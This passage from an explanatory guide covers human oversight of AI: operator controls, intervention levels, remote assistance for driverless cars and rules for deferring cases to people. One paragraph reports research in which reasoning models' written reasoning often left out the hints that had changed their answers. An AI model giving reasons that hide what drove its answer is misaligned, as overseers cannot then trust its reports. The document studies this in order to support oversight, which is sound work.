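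Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, which matches the earlier findings. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. Over-reliance also fell more when explanations were easier to understand or when the payment for correct answers was larger. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

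The two sets of results are compatible. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to read the rest to check the answer. A proposed route through a maze is much easier to check than to find. Many workplace explanations are more like the highlighted words than the route, and medical or engineering judgements may lack the definite solution that a maze has. The maze studies show that explanations can help under the right conditions, but designers have to establish that their task meets those conditions. Designers can also make operators think, for instance by asking them to decide before they see the model's answer, but this addresses the operators' habits rather than the quality of the explanation.

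### Reasons written by language models

Language models can easily produce a fluent explanation for any answer, which makes their explanations hard to judge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they had in the study by Bansal and colleagues. People relied less on wrong answers when they had something to check, either sources provided by the model or contradictions in its explanation.

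In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often language models were right when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

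The model's written reasons may also leave out what determined its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but a designer can run the same test on any model. Until a model passes it, the operator should treat the model's reasons, including those in an agent's trace, as claims to check.

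### Making errors quick to find

The evidence supports showing operators information that lets them check the output faster than they could do the task themselves, and placing it on the material they are checking. An explanation should also look different when the model is wrong. If it is equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong, operators will accept more wrong outputs as well as more correct ones.

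A paragraph about abnormal vibration and bearing wear at pump 3 would fit a real fault and a badly fitted sensor equally well. The screen could instead plot vibration and bearing temperature on the same time axis, with a vertical line marking when the technician replaced the sensor. If vibration jumps at that line while temperature stays level, the operator can see within seconds that the sensor is the likelier cause. If both curves began rising two days before the replacement, the warning is probably right. A short prediction beside the curves would remind the operator to consider both causes.

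Operators cannot check some outputs quickly. For example, a model may predict a failure from a pattern across thousands of readings, which no operator could verify in ten minutes. Listing the most influential readings would then make operators more confident in the prediction without helping them find mistakes. A calibrated probability and a note of the model's known limits are better than such a list. Plotting a handheld meter's reading on the vibration curve would also help.

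## Capturing what the operator means

An operator who compares the curves for pump 3 may conclude that the new vibration sensor is loose. If the only control is a reject button, the click records that the operator disagrees but not why. An hour later, the model reads the same sensor and may issue the same warning. The interface has to capture enough of what the operator means for the system to respond correctly, without requiring more effort than the operator can spare during a busy shift.

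### Types of control

| Control | Example at pump 3 | What it conveys | What it leaves ambiguous | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Reject the warning | Whether the operator will act on the output | Why: a healthy pump, a bad sensor or a repair that can wait | One click |
| Edit | Move the repair to Friday | The output the operator wants | Whether the original was wrong or just inconvenient | Seconds for a date, minutes for a report |
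| Choose among options | Pick "loose sensor" from a list of causes | The best of the answers on offer | Whether it is right or only the nearest | Reading the whole list |
| Mark a region | Select the jump in the vibration curve | Where the problem is | What is wrong there | Careful pointing |
| Set a value | Raise the vibration limit | An exact quantity | How sure the operator is, and how long the value should last | Finding the control and knowing the units |
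| Free text | "Ignore the sensor, it's new" | A reason in the operator's own terms | What the words refer to and how far they apply | Typing, then checking the system's interpretation |
| Take over | Run the changeover by hand | That the operator will do the work | Why, and when the system should resume | Full attention until the system resumes |

A single reject button is the quickest control but also one of the most ambiguous. A designer can make a rejection clearer by replacing it with "Sensor fault", "Pump healthy", "Repair can wait" and "Other". This adds a second or two, and "Sensor fault" can immediately lead to the control that removes the sensor from the calculation.

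A list of reasons can produce misleading answers when the right one is missing. An operator who suspects a blocked inlet, but finds only a worn bearing and a loose sensor on the list, may pick whichever seems closer. The system can't distinguish that choice from a confident one. Adding a "None of these" option avoids the problem, and if operators use it often, the list probably lacks a common cause.

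Free text lets operators give reasons that nobody foresaw, such as a smell of burning, but a person or a language model must interpret it. When an operator takes over, the system records a long series of actions but may still not capture the reason for them. For urgent decisions, it makes sense to let the operator act with one click and add the details once the pump is safe.

### Herrmann's six levels

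The same control can serve different purposes. Typing a new vibration limit might suppress one warning, test an idea or change how the plant treats its pumps next week. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions into six levels of mental effort, which he judges mainly by how much the person has to plan and anticipate. The taxonomy covers continuous control, such as automatic parking, and decisions about single cases, such as an order of goods. The examples in the table's middle columns are his.

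| Level | Continuous control | Single cases | At pump 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interrupt or reject | Pause automatic parking until some children have passed | Hold one order until a storm is over | Reject the warning until new information arrives |
| 2. Take over or modify | Drive by hand past a construction site | Enter the special requirements of an emergency | Keep the diagnosis but change the repair date |
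| 3. Change data, thresholds or rules temporarily | Drive more slowly through a scenic landscape | Stop treating certain goods as a priority | Raise the vibration limit for this warning only |
| 4. Explore | Raise a heating alarm's threshold to see whether a needless alarm stops | Avoid a road to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster | Raise the limit and replay old cases |
| 5. Influence the future | Reduce watering for several days | Delay certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties | Raise the limit next week for pumps with new sensors |
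| 6. Influence connected processes or cases | Delay several appliances in a smart home until the sun is back | Hold an order until a court ruling, although other deliveries depend on it | Postpone two repairs while keeping enough cooling available |

In another of Herrmann's examples, a model recommends replacing a pump because its pressure fluctuates. The operator rejects the warning to find out whether the pump will last, with a spare ready in case it doesn't. At level 3, the operator could instead raise the threshold for tolerable fluctuations. At level 4, they check whether earlier, correct warnings would still have appeared under the higher threshold.

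Suppose that a plant issues a warning when vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second, and the operator thinks that 9 would be safe. The plant has 40 past warnings with known outcomes, and 12 of them preceded real failures. A limit of 9 would have removed 25 of the warnings, saving 22 needless inspections but missing 3 failures. If a missed failure costs fifty times as much as an inspection, those 3 failures would cost as much as 150 inspections, so keeping the limit at 7 would be better. Past warnings are enough to test a higher limit, but testing a lower one would also require readings from pumps that never triggered a warning.

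Each level needs something different from the interface. A rejection needs a condition for looking at the case again, and a temporary threshold needs a boundary so that it doesn't affect other pumps. Exploration has to run on a copy so that an operator testing an idea doesn't switch off a live warning. At level 5 the interface needs start and end dates, and at level 6 it needs to show which other decisions the change will affect.

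Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and ran no experiments to test them. The order is questionable in places, since driving by hand through heavy traffic (level 2) probably takes more effort than lowering the car's speed setting (level 3). He reports finding no complete interface of the kind he proposes, only single features such as the party button on a heating system. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist of what operators may want to do than as a measure of their workload.

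### This case, or from now on

Herrmann calls a permanent change to the system a reconfiguration rather than an intervention. His example is an office coffee machine. Someone who turns a knob to get more water might want a weaker cup now, or want every later cup to be weaker. If the machine keeps the setting, the next person gets coffee they didn't ask for. A better machine would let the user choose whether the change applies to this cup or to all future cups.

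The operator of pump 3 needs the same choice. After they mark the vibration sensor as faulty, the screen could offer "this warning only", "until calibration" and "until someone changes it". The narrowest option is usually the safest default, because a correction applied too broadly may suppress a real warning without anyone noticing. If the correction is too narrow, the operator will notice because they have to repeat it, which is annoying.

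People also forget to end temporary changes. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake assistant because it reacts to cars joining from a slip road, and sometimes fail to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it resumes and signals that it is back on. At the plant, calibration may be a better end point than a set time, since the sensor could still be uncalibrated at 6 a.m. The screen can end the exclusion at calibration and remind the operator at 6 a.m. if nobody has calibrated the sensor.

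Automatic resumption is dangerous where people work on the equipment. If an operator pauses the changeover so that a technician can open the standby pump, a timer must not resume the changeover. The system should stay paused until someone confirms that the technician has finished.

Frequent repetition of the same intervention suggests that the system needs changing. If drivers suspend the brake assistant at every slip road, the manufacturer could make the truck suspend it there automatically, with a clear warning in the cab. At the plant, if operators keep excluding new sensors on the sensors' first day, an engineer could add a settling period for all new sensors. Herrmann would let the system suggest such changes but leave the decision to people. A plant might let any shift operator exclude a sensor for one night but require an engineer's approval to change the rule.

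### Confirming the input and undoing it

Herrmann lists seven requirements for an intervention interface and says that no empirical studies have yet derived such requirements. They translate readily into things to check at pump 3:

- Before acting, the operator can see what they may change and what effect it is likely to have.
- Everyone affected, including the next shift, can see when the intervention starts and ends and who controls what.
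- The control is as easy to reach and use as an emergency stop.
- The operator can end the intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary.
- The system records the intervention and its effects, and the operator can add a reason.
- The operator can choose among the levels that suit the work, from a rejection to a change in future cases.
- The operator can correct sensing, deciding and acting separately, for example by excluding a sensor, changing a limit or cancelling the changeover.

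The second requirement includes showing the operator how the system understood their input. Suppose the operator types "ignore the sensor, it's new". A language model might take this to mean the vibration sensor on pump 3, every new sensor in the plant, or the whole warning. Repeating the sentence back would hide the misunderstanding, because the words would look right. The screen should state the interpretation in the system's own terms:

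*Vibration sensor on pump 3 excluded from tonight's warning until calibration. Failure probability: 80% before, 35% now.*

This names the object, the change, its duration and its effect, so the operator can spot a mistake in any of them. Each part should be editable, so the operator doesn't have to retype the instruction when only the duration is wrong. If the correction made no difference, as with most of the adjustments in the dermatology study by Furby and colleagues, the screen should show that. Otherwise, an operator can't tell a correction that had no effect from one the system never received.

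When the system should ask for confirmation depends on whether the operator can reverse the change. The system can exclude a sensor immediately and offer an undo button, because restoring the sensor restores the earlier calculation. Stopping a pump or sending a repair crew home has effects outside the software, so the screen should first show how the system interpreted the operator's input and wait for confirmation. The interface should also make clear what the undo button can't reverse. If the crew has already left, cancelling the rejection of a warning may restore the warning but won't bring the crew back.

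### Questions and answers in driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars employ people to help the vehicles remotely, and their tools include most of the controls described above. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that its cars and remote agents communicate mainly through questions and answers. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, for example, the car may send an agent a question about which lane they close. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it and see a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent can then indicate a closed lane, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.

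Companies differ in what they have remote staff do. In Motional's *Smart Choices*, a stopped robotaxi generates several ways forward for an agent to check. Motional also shows an agent drawing a path around a stuck vehicle. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla lets its remote staff take over and drive at up to 10 miles per hour. Taking over needs a faster connection than answering a question, and the report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

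Waymo says its agents only give advice. According to a company letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the car stays in control while it waits, resolves most of its questions before an agent replies, and can reject the reply. Agents don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. An agent therefore usually hasn't seen what led up to a scene, so the question has to include much of the context.

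*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which an agent gave a self-driving car a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

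The question combines two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that either is false, or that the agent couldn't see the signals. NTSB doesn't report what the agent saw or which answers the screen offered. Whatever the cause turns out to be, a safer design would ask about the bus and the signals separately and offer "can't tell" for each. It would also show several seconds of video, because a still frame could catch the lights between flashes.

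The agent also needs to know what the car will do with the answer. An agent may take less care when describing a scene than when giving permission to pass a bus carrying children, yet here a description worked as permission. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that its staff can see the actions the car intends to take. In Austin, a line under the question could have warned that the car would drive on if the agent answered "No". The car should stay where it is if the agent answers "can't tell", because waiting delays it by only a few seconds, while passing could kill a child.

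All seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office argues that the Austin incident, in which one car followed a wrong answer, casts doubt on this claim. A car can reject a proposed path if it detects a cyclist there, but it is harder to reject the answer to a question sent because the software was uncertain. One remedy is to send the question to a second agent whenever the first answer would let the car pass something it had stopped for. If each agent is wrong once in 100 cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. But two agents who watch the same unclear video are likely to make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller.

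Better questions wouldn't solve the whole problem, because software can also cause incidents. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the stop arm retracted. Waymo's engineers traced this to the software and changed it. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Investigators need a record of each question, the video on the agent's screen, the answer and the car's response to find out which incidents came from software and which from agents. Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle.

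### Recording the reason

The same log can become training data, and an answer recorded without its reason can then cause further errors. If a developer used the Austin agent's "No" to label the video, the model would learn that a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms has no active signals. Motional says its remote sessions create training data, so the quality of such answers can matter long after the session ends.

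Rejected warnings carry a similar risk. Suppose that operators reject 50 pump warnings in a year, for the following reasons:

| Reason | Rejections | What the model learns if the developer labels the case "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| The readings were sound and the pump was healthy | 20 | A useful correction |
| A sensor was loose | 15 | That violent vibration is harmless |
| The pump was damaged, but the repair could wait | 15 | That damaged pumps are healthy |

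Only 20 of the 50 cases are safe to use with that label. In the third group, the model was right and the operator agreed with its diagnosis, so training on these rejections would make the model worse. The click looks the same in all 50 cases, but if the reasons are recorded, the developer can keep the first group, correct or discard the readings in the second, and label the third as damaged. A recorded reason can be mistaken, so the developer should check it against the inspection report or the pump's later condition where possible.

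A useful record therefore contains the output and evidence on the screen, the model's version, the operator's action and its duration, the reason for the action, its effect and eventually the outcome. The system can fill in everything except the reason, so the operator has little to enter. An operator who chose "Sensor fault" when rejecting the warning has already given the reason.

*An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface for collecting people's reasons in a form that a model can learn from directly. People draw arrows on a chart of labelled examples, each pointing from an example towards the region where its label should change. During training, the software penalises the model if its probability for the example's current class doesn't fall along the arrow. For a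 pump that the model wrongly calls healthy, the arrow might point towards lower bearing temperatures, meaning that the pump would be healthy if it were cooler. The demonstration used artificial data with two measurements per example and included no user study. Operators would find such arrows much harder to draw for a model with thousands of inputs.

The organisation also affects what people write. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject a model's result only if their organisation protects or encourages that decision. Waymo immediately removes agents from live work after a mistake and requires them to retrain. This may protect the next car, but people who expect a penalty may also give the reason that is easiest to defend. A plant could reduce this pressure by reviewing rejections to improve the model, and by treating a well-founded rejection that proves wrong differently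 from carelessness.

### How control affects people

Control also changes how people feel about a model, sometimes without improving their decisions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's reluctance to use a model once they know it makes mistakes. In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 school students on a mathematics test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely, and a fourth saw the forecasts and could use them as they liked.

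People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. In the second experiment, the size of the permitted changes made little difference to this preference. In the third, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to believe the model was better than they were. Tighter limits on the changes led to more accurate forecasts once people had received feedback.

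The improvement came from relying more on a model that was generally more accurate than the participants. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made a model's forecasts worse. Allowing small adjustments is therefore a good way to win acceptance for an accurate model, but a poor safeguard against its errors. An operator who is allowed to move a repair by one day might accept the schedule more readily, but still can't correct a wrong diagnosis.

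A control may please people even when it does nothing. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings for choosing what appeared first, whether or not the settings worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, found a much smaller placebo effect. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* tested a related question in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, and found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred unless it actually made that outcome more likely.

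The later results suggest that useless controls don't reliably fool people. But those studies tested feeds and lottery-like choices, which differ from industrial work, where an operator may have to wait days to learn whether a correction helped. So operators' satisfaction is still weak evidence that a control works, and the before-and-after figures on the pump screen are a better check.

Asking people for corrections can also lower their trust. In a 2020 experiment with a simulated system for detecting objects in images, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found that people who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy improved in response. This may be because looking for errors makes them more memorable. The forecasting experiments may have found the opposite effect partly because their participants changed forecasts that determined their own pay,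 while these participants were helping to improve a system.

An operator who over-relies on a model should trust it less. But lower trust becomes a problem if the model has improved and operators keep rejecting correct warnings because they remember the old mistakes. A plant can counter this by telling operators what happened to their corrections. For example, the warning screen could show that the model now ignores new sensors until they are calibrated, along with its record of right and wrong warnings since the change.

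## Deciding when to ask the operator

No operator can review every output of a model that produces thousands a day, so the system needs a rule for choosing which cases to send to the operator. Researchers call it deferral when a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. In the simplest arrangement, the operator sees the model's answer and keeps or overrides it, and the designer has to work out when that review is worth the operator's time.

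### The rule for a single case

The answer depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the model's answer is wrong;
- *C*, the cost of a wrong final decision;
- *a*, the cost of a review, which is mostly the operator's time;
- *d*, the operator's catch rate;
- *f*, the operator's false-override rate.

Suppose again that there are only two possible answers. If the system acts without asking, the expected cost is *pC*. If it asks, the expected cost is

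*a* + *p*(1 − *d*)*C* + (1 − *p*)*fC*,

which adds up the review, the errors the operator misses and the correct answers the operator spoils. Asking pays when this total is less than *pC*. Rearranging gives

*p* > (*a* + *fC*) / ((*d* + *f*)*C*).

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000, a review costs 5, and the operator catches 80% of errors but wrongly overrides 2% of correct answers. Asking the operator is then worthwhile when the model's probability of error is above 25/820, or about 3.0%. If the operator never overrode a correct answer, the threshold would be 5/800, or about 0.6%.

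A false-override rate of 2% matters so much because most of the model's answers near the threshold are correct. In 1,000 cases where the model has a 1% chance of error, the operator catches 8 of the 10 errors, which saves 8,000, and the reviews cost 5,000. But the operator also overrides about 20 of the 990 correct answers, which costs 19,800, so asking loses 16,800. With no false overrides, it would gain 3,000. Halving the cost of a review lowers the threshold only to 2.7%, while halving the false-override rate lowers it to 1.9%. A display that helps operators recognise correct outputs may therefore be more useful than one that saves them a few seconds. The plant has to measure the operator's catch rate and false-override rate in tests, because guesses could put the threshold in the wrong place.

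Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between, where the result could change the decision. An operator's review is also an imperfect test, and it is wasted on cases where the decision is almost certain to stay the same.

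*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simpler rule for software that reads financial documents. The rule assumes that a fixed share *r* of answers is wrong after review, whether or not the model was right. Review is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the model is wrong, is greater than *r* + *a*/*C*, where *a* is the cost of a review and *C* is the cost of an error. If *r* is 2% and a review costs 5, the threshold is 2.5% for a field where an error costs 1,000, and 12% for one where it costs 50. A single confidence threshold for the whole document would be wrong for at least one of these fields.

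### Unequal mistakes

Charging the same amount for a missed error and a false override is often unrealistic. If the model wrongly recommends scrapping a pump and the operator agrees, the plant may lose 100,000. If the operator wrongly refuses, the plant can still scrap the pump next week, at a cost of perhaps 1,000. Writing *K* for the cost of a false override, the rule becomes

*p* > (*a* + *fK*) / (*dC* + *fK*).

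With the same operator, the threshold is about 0.03%, so the system should ask almost every time. If both mistakes cost 100,000, the threshold would be 2.4%. High stakes alone do little to lower it, but it drops sharply when wrongly refusing an action costs much less than wrongly taking it, as it usually does when the action is irreversible.

How serious an error is can also depend on the model's answer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Its illustrative scenario assigns a penalty of 100 to missing a warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should ask the operator about a "safe" prediction when its chance of error exceeds 1%, but about a "too warm" prediction only when it exceeds 33%.

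### More cases than the operator can review

Suppose the model handles 2,000 cases a day and 300 of them cross the 3.0% threshold. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes ten hours. If the only reviewer has five hours, the plant has to send fewer cases, review them faster, group them or add staff. To compare these options, assume that half of the 300 cases have a 10% chance of error and half have a 4% chance, and keep the costs from the first example.

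| Choice | Cases reviewed | Reviewer's time | Daily saving after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold, so that only the 10% cases remain | 150 | 5 hours | 8,550 |
| Hurry: one minute per case, and the catch rate falls to 60% | 300 | 5 hours | 6,270 |
| Improve the display: one minute per case, with the same catch rate | 300 | 5 hours | 10,470 |
| Group the cases in pairs with a shared cause, at two minutes per pair | 300 | 5 hours | 10,470 |
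| Add five hours of staff time | 300 | 10 hours | 9,720 |

Hurrying is the worst choice here, even though it covers every case that crossed the threshold. Raising the threshold loses little, because the 4% cases save only 7.8 each on average, compared with 57 for each of the others. Grouping works when one fact settles several cases, such as a faulty reference sensor that affects two pumps. But one wrong judgement then causes errors in every case in the group.

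When the review budget is fixed, the system has to rank the cases. According to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), the best cases to review are those with a probability closest to 50%, provided that all errors cost the same, the probabilities are calibrated and reviewers make no mistakes. When the costs differ, Yu and colleagues rank cases by how much a review is expected to save. A 5% chance of missing a pump failure can then rank above a 40% chance of a needless inspection.

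A daily total also leaves out waiting time. If thirty cases arrive in ten minutes, the last one waits an hour even though the reviewer has time for all of them that day. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate a threshold that changes with the backlog, because each new request also delays the ones after it. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly finds that congestion raises the error risk at which review becomes worthwhile. In the first example, if the delays from sending one more case cost 20, the threshold rises from 3.0% to 5.5%.

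Reviewers also get tired, partly because of the system's own requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which is about approving agents' actions, therefore treats the reviewer's reliability as falling with the number of requests. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at a workshop. They correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If tiredness doubled the false-override rate in the pump example to 4%, the threshold would rise to 5.4%. A system that kept asking at 3.0% would send cases that the operator was likely to make worse.

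### Learning to defer

So far, the rule has used one catch rate and one false-override rate for every case, but operators are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer trains the system to predict when the operator will do better than the model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced it as an extension of rejection learning, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure, regardless of who will answer instead. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

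In the standard version, the person decides a deferred case instead of reviewing the model's answer. The system should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. For example, suppose the model is 70% sure that pump 3 has a worn bearing. The model should decide if operators diagnose 60% of similar alarms correctly, but the operator should decide if that figure is 85%.

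*Who Should Predict?* (2023) describes a simple way to build such a system. The developer trains the model as usual, trains a second model to predict when the person will be wrong, and defers each case where the first model is more likely to err than the person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) instead train the model and the deferral rule together. Training can then focus on the cases that the person finds hard, which helps most when data are scarce or the model is small.

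Both methods need examples that contain the input, the true answer and the person's own answer. A plant's log of overrides is a poor substitute, because the operators had already seen the model's answer and the log covers only the cases they received. The examples should also come from realistic conditions. An engineer who diagnoses old alarms without time pressure will probably be more accurate than an operator who has two minutes at night. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many people may be enough, since people tend to make similar mistakes, but a system trained this way can't account for one operator being unusually good at electrical faults.

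Information that the operator has and the model lacks is harder to account for. The system can learn that operators do well on alarms from recently replaced sensors if its input includes the installation date. But it can't detect that a technician has just told the operator about a loose cable, so the operator needs a way to claim a case that the system didn't send.

The operator's accuracy can change during a shift too. Mou and colleagues give the deferral rule a record of whether the person's recent answers were right, so that it sends fewer cases when accuracy falls. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of cases the person has already handled. Both methods were more accurate than standard learning to defer, but both were tested with simulated experts. The first method would also be hard to use at the plant,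 where it can take ten days to find out whether an operator was right.

A simpler rule may work just as well. In the river study, Yu and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which predictions to review. A rule based only on the model's confidence cost 0.416 per day, while two versions of learning to defer cost 1.048 and 1.310. Both versions left the prediction model unchanged and learned from simulated reviewers, so learning to defer could still do better in other settings. Their own method, which combined six signs of a likely error, ranked errors slightly better than confidence did but still cost 0.567 per day. A plant should therefore get a calibrated threshold working before collecting data for a more complex method.

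### Confident mistakes and unfamiliar cases

Every rule so far needs an estimate of the model's chance of error, and that estimate can be badly wrong. If a loose sensor produces readings that look exactly like bearing wear, the model may be 98% confident in the wrong diagnosis, and a confidence threshold would probably not send the case to the operator.

Feedback from reviews doesn't necessarily correct the problem. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system learns the true answer only for cases it defers. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on some kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and gets no data to correct the estimate. Their algorithm starts from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and defers more often until it has enough evidence. A plant could also send the operator a random sample of confident outputs. Checking 20 of the 1,700 unreviewed cases each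 day would take 40 minutes a day and produce 600 checked answers in a month. If the model's estimated error rate on these cases was 1%, the plant would expect about 6 errors, so finding 24 would show that the estimate was too low.

Language models can decide for themselves when to ask, but they differ greatly in how readily they do so. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a loan application would be approved, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or ask a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would ask half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning they would usually ask even if they were certain to be right. When they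 weren't told the likely accuracy, the models were overconfident in 66% of the comparisons.

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, a model should ask whenever accuracy is below 75%. When told this ratio and given extra reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87.1% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 78.8%. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software can compare a probability with a threshold without error. It is safer to have the model estimate the probability, check that its estimates are calibrated, and have software apply the threshold.

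To detect unfamiliar cases, the system can measure how far an input is from the training data. Yu and colleagues treated any day with unusual readings as having at least a 50% chance of error. When they applied the model to ten other river stations, this check flagged every day, so the system always asked for a review. That gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but this result assumes perfect reviewers with unlimited time. The check also misses changes that leave the readings looking normal. For example, if the plant switches to a new lubricant, the same temperature could mean something different.

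### Rules that don't depend on confidence

Designers can add rules that send a case to the operator however confident the model is:

| Rule | Example at pump 3 | Why confidence isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Ask before scrapping the pump | Even a very small chance of error may be too high |
| Scope | Ask before changing the vibration limit for every pump | One mistake could affect the whole plant |
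| Novelty | Ask about the first warnings from a new type of pump | Nobody has checked the model's confidence on such pumps |

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing rules for when to ask a person into the specification of software built around agents. The specification states where human review is mandatory, where an agent may request it and where it is unnecessary. Separate software allows, blocks or modifies each action, or sends it to a person, so an agent can't skip a mandatory review, however confident it is. In the prototype's test runs, a script approved every request automatically, so the runs show that the software can pause an action but provide no evidence about people's judgement.

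Requests triggered by a rule take up operators' limited time, just as other requests do. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. He recommends reserving review for actions such as large transfers to new recipients, and asking what risk each checkpoint reduces. As an executive at a technology vendor, he has an interest in more automation, but his question is useful. If operators have approved the same kind of request 500 times and no problem has emerged, the plant should consider removing or narrowing the rule.

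### Alert load in hospitals and control rooms

Hospital software that warns doctors about drugs illustrates the effects of asking too often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. By these figures, about four of the original 48 alerts were significant, so even if the redesign kept all four, about eight of the remaining 12 would still be insignificant.

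*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates for medication alerts can still exceed 90%. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a study in UK hospitals found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study collected data at a single point in time and relied partly on the nurses' own accounts, so it can't establish that the number of alerts was the cause.

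A high override rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes that people may override an alert because it is a duplicate or a known exception. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a perfect clinician would override 92% of them. The harm comes from overriding the other 8%, and the overall rate doesn't show how often that happens.

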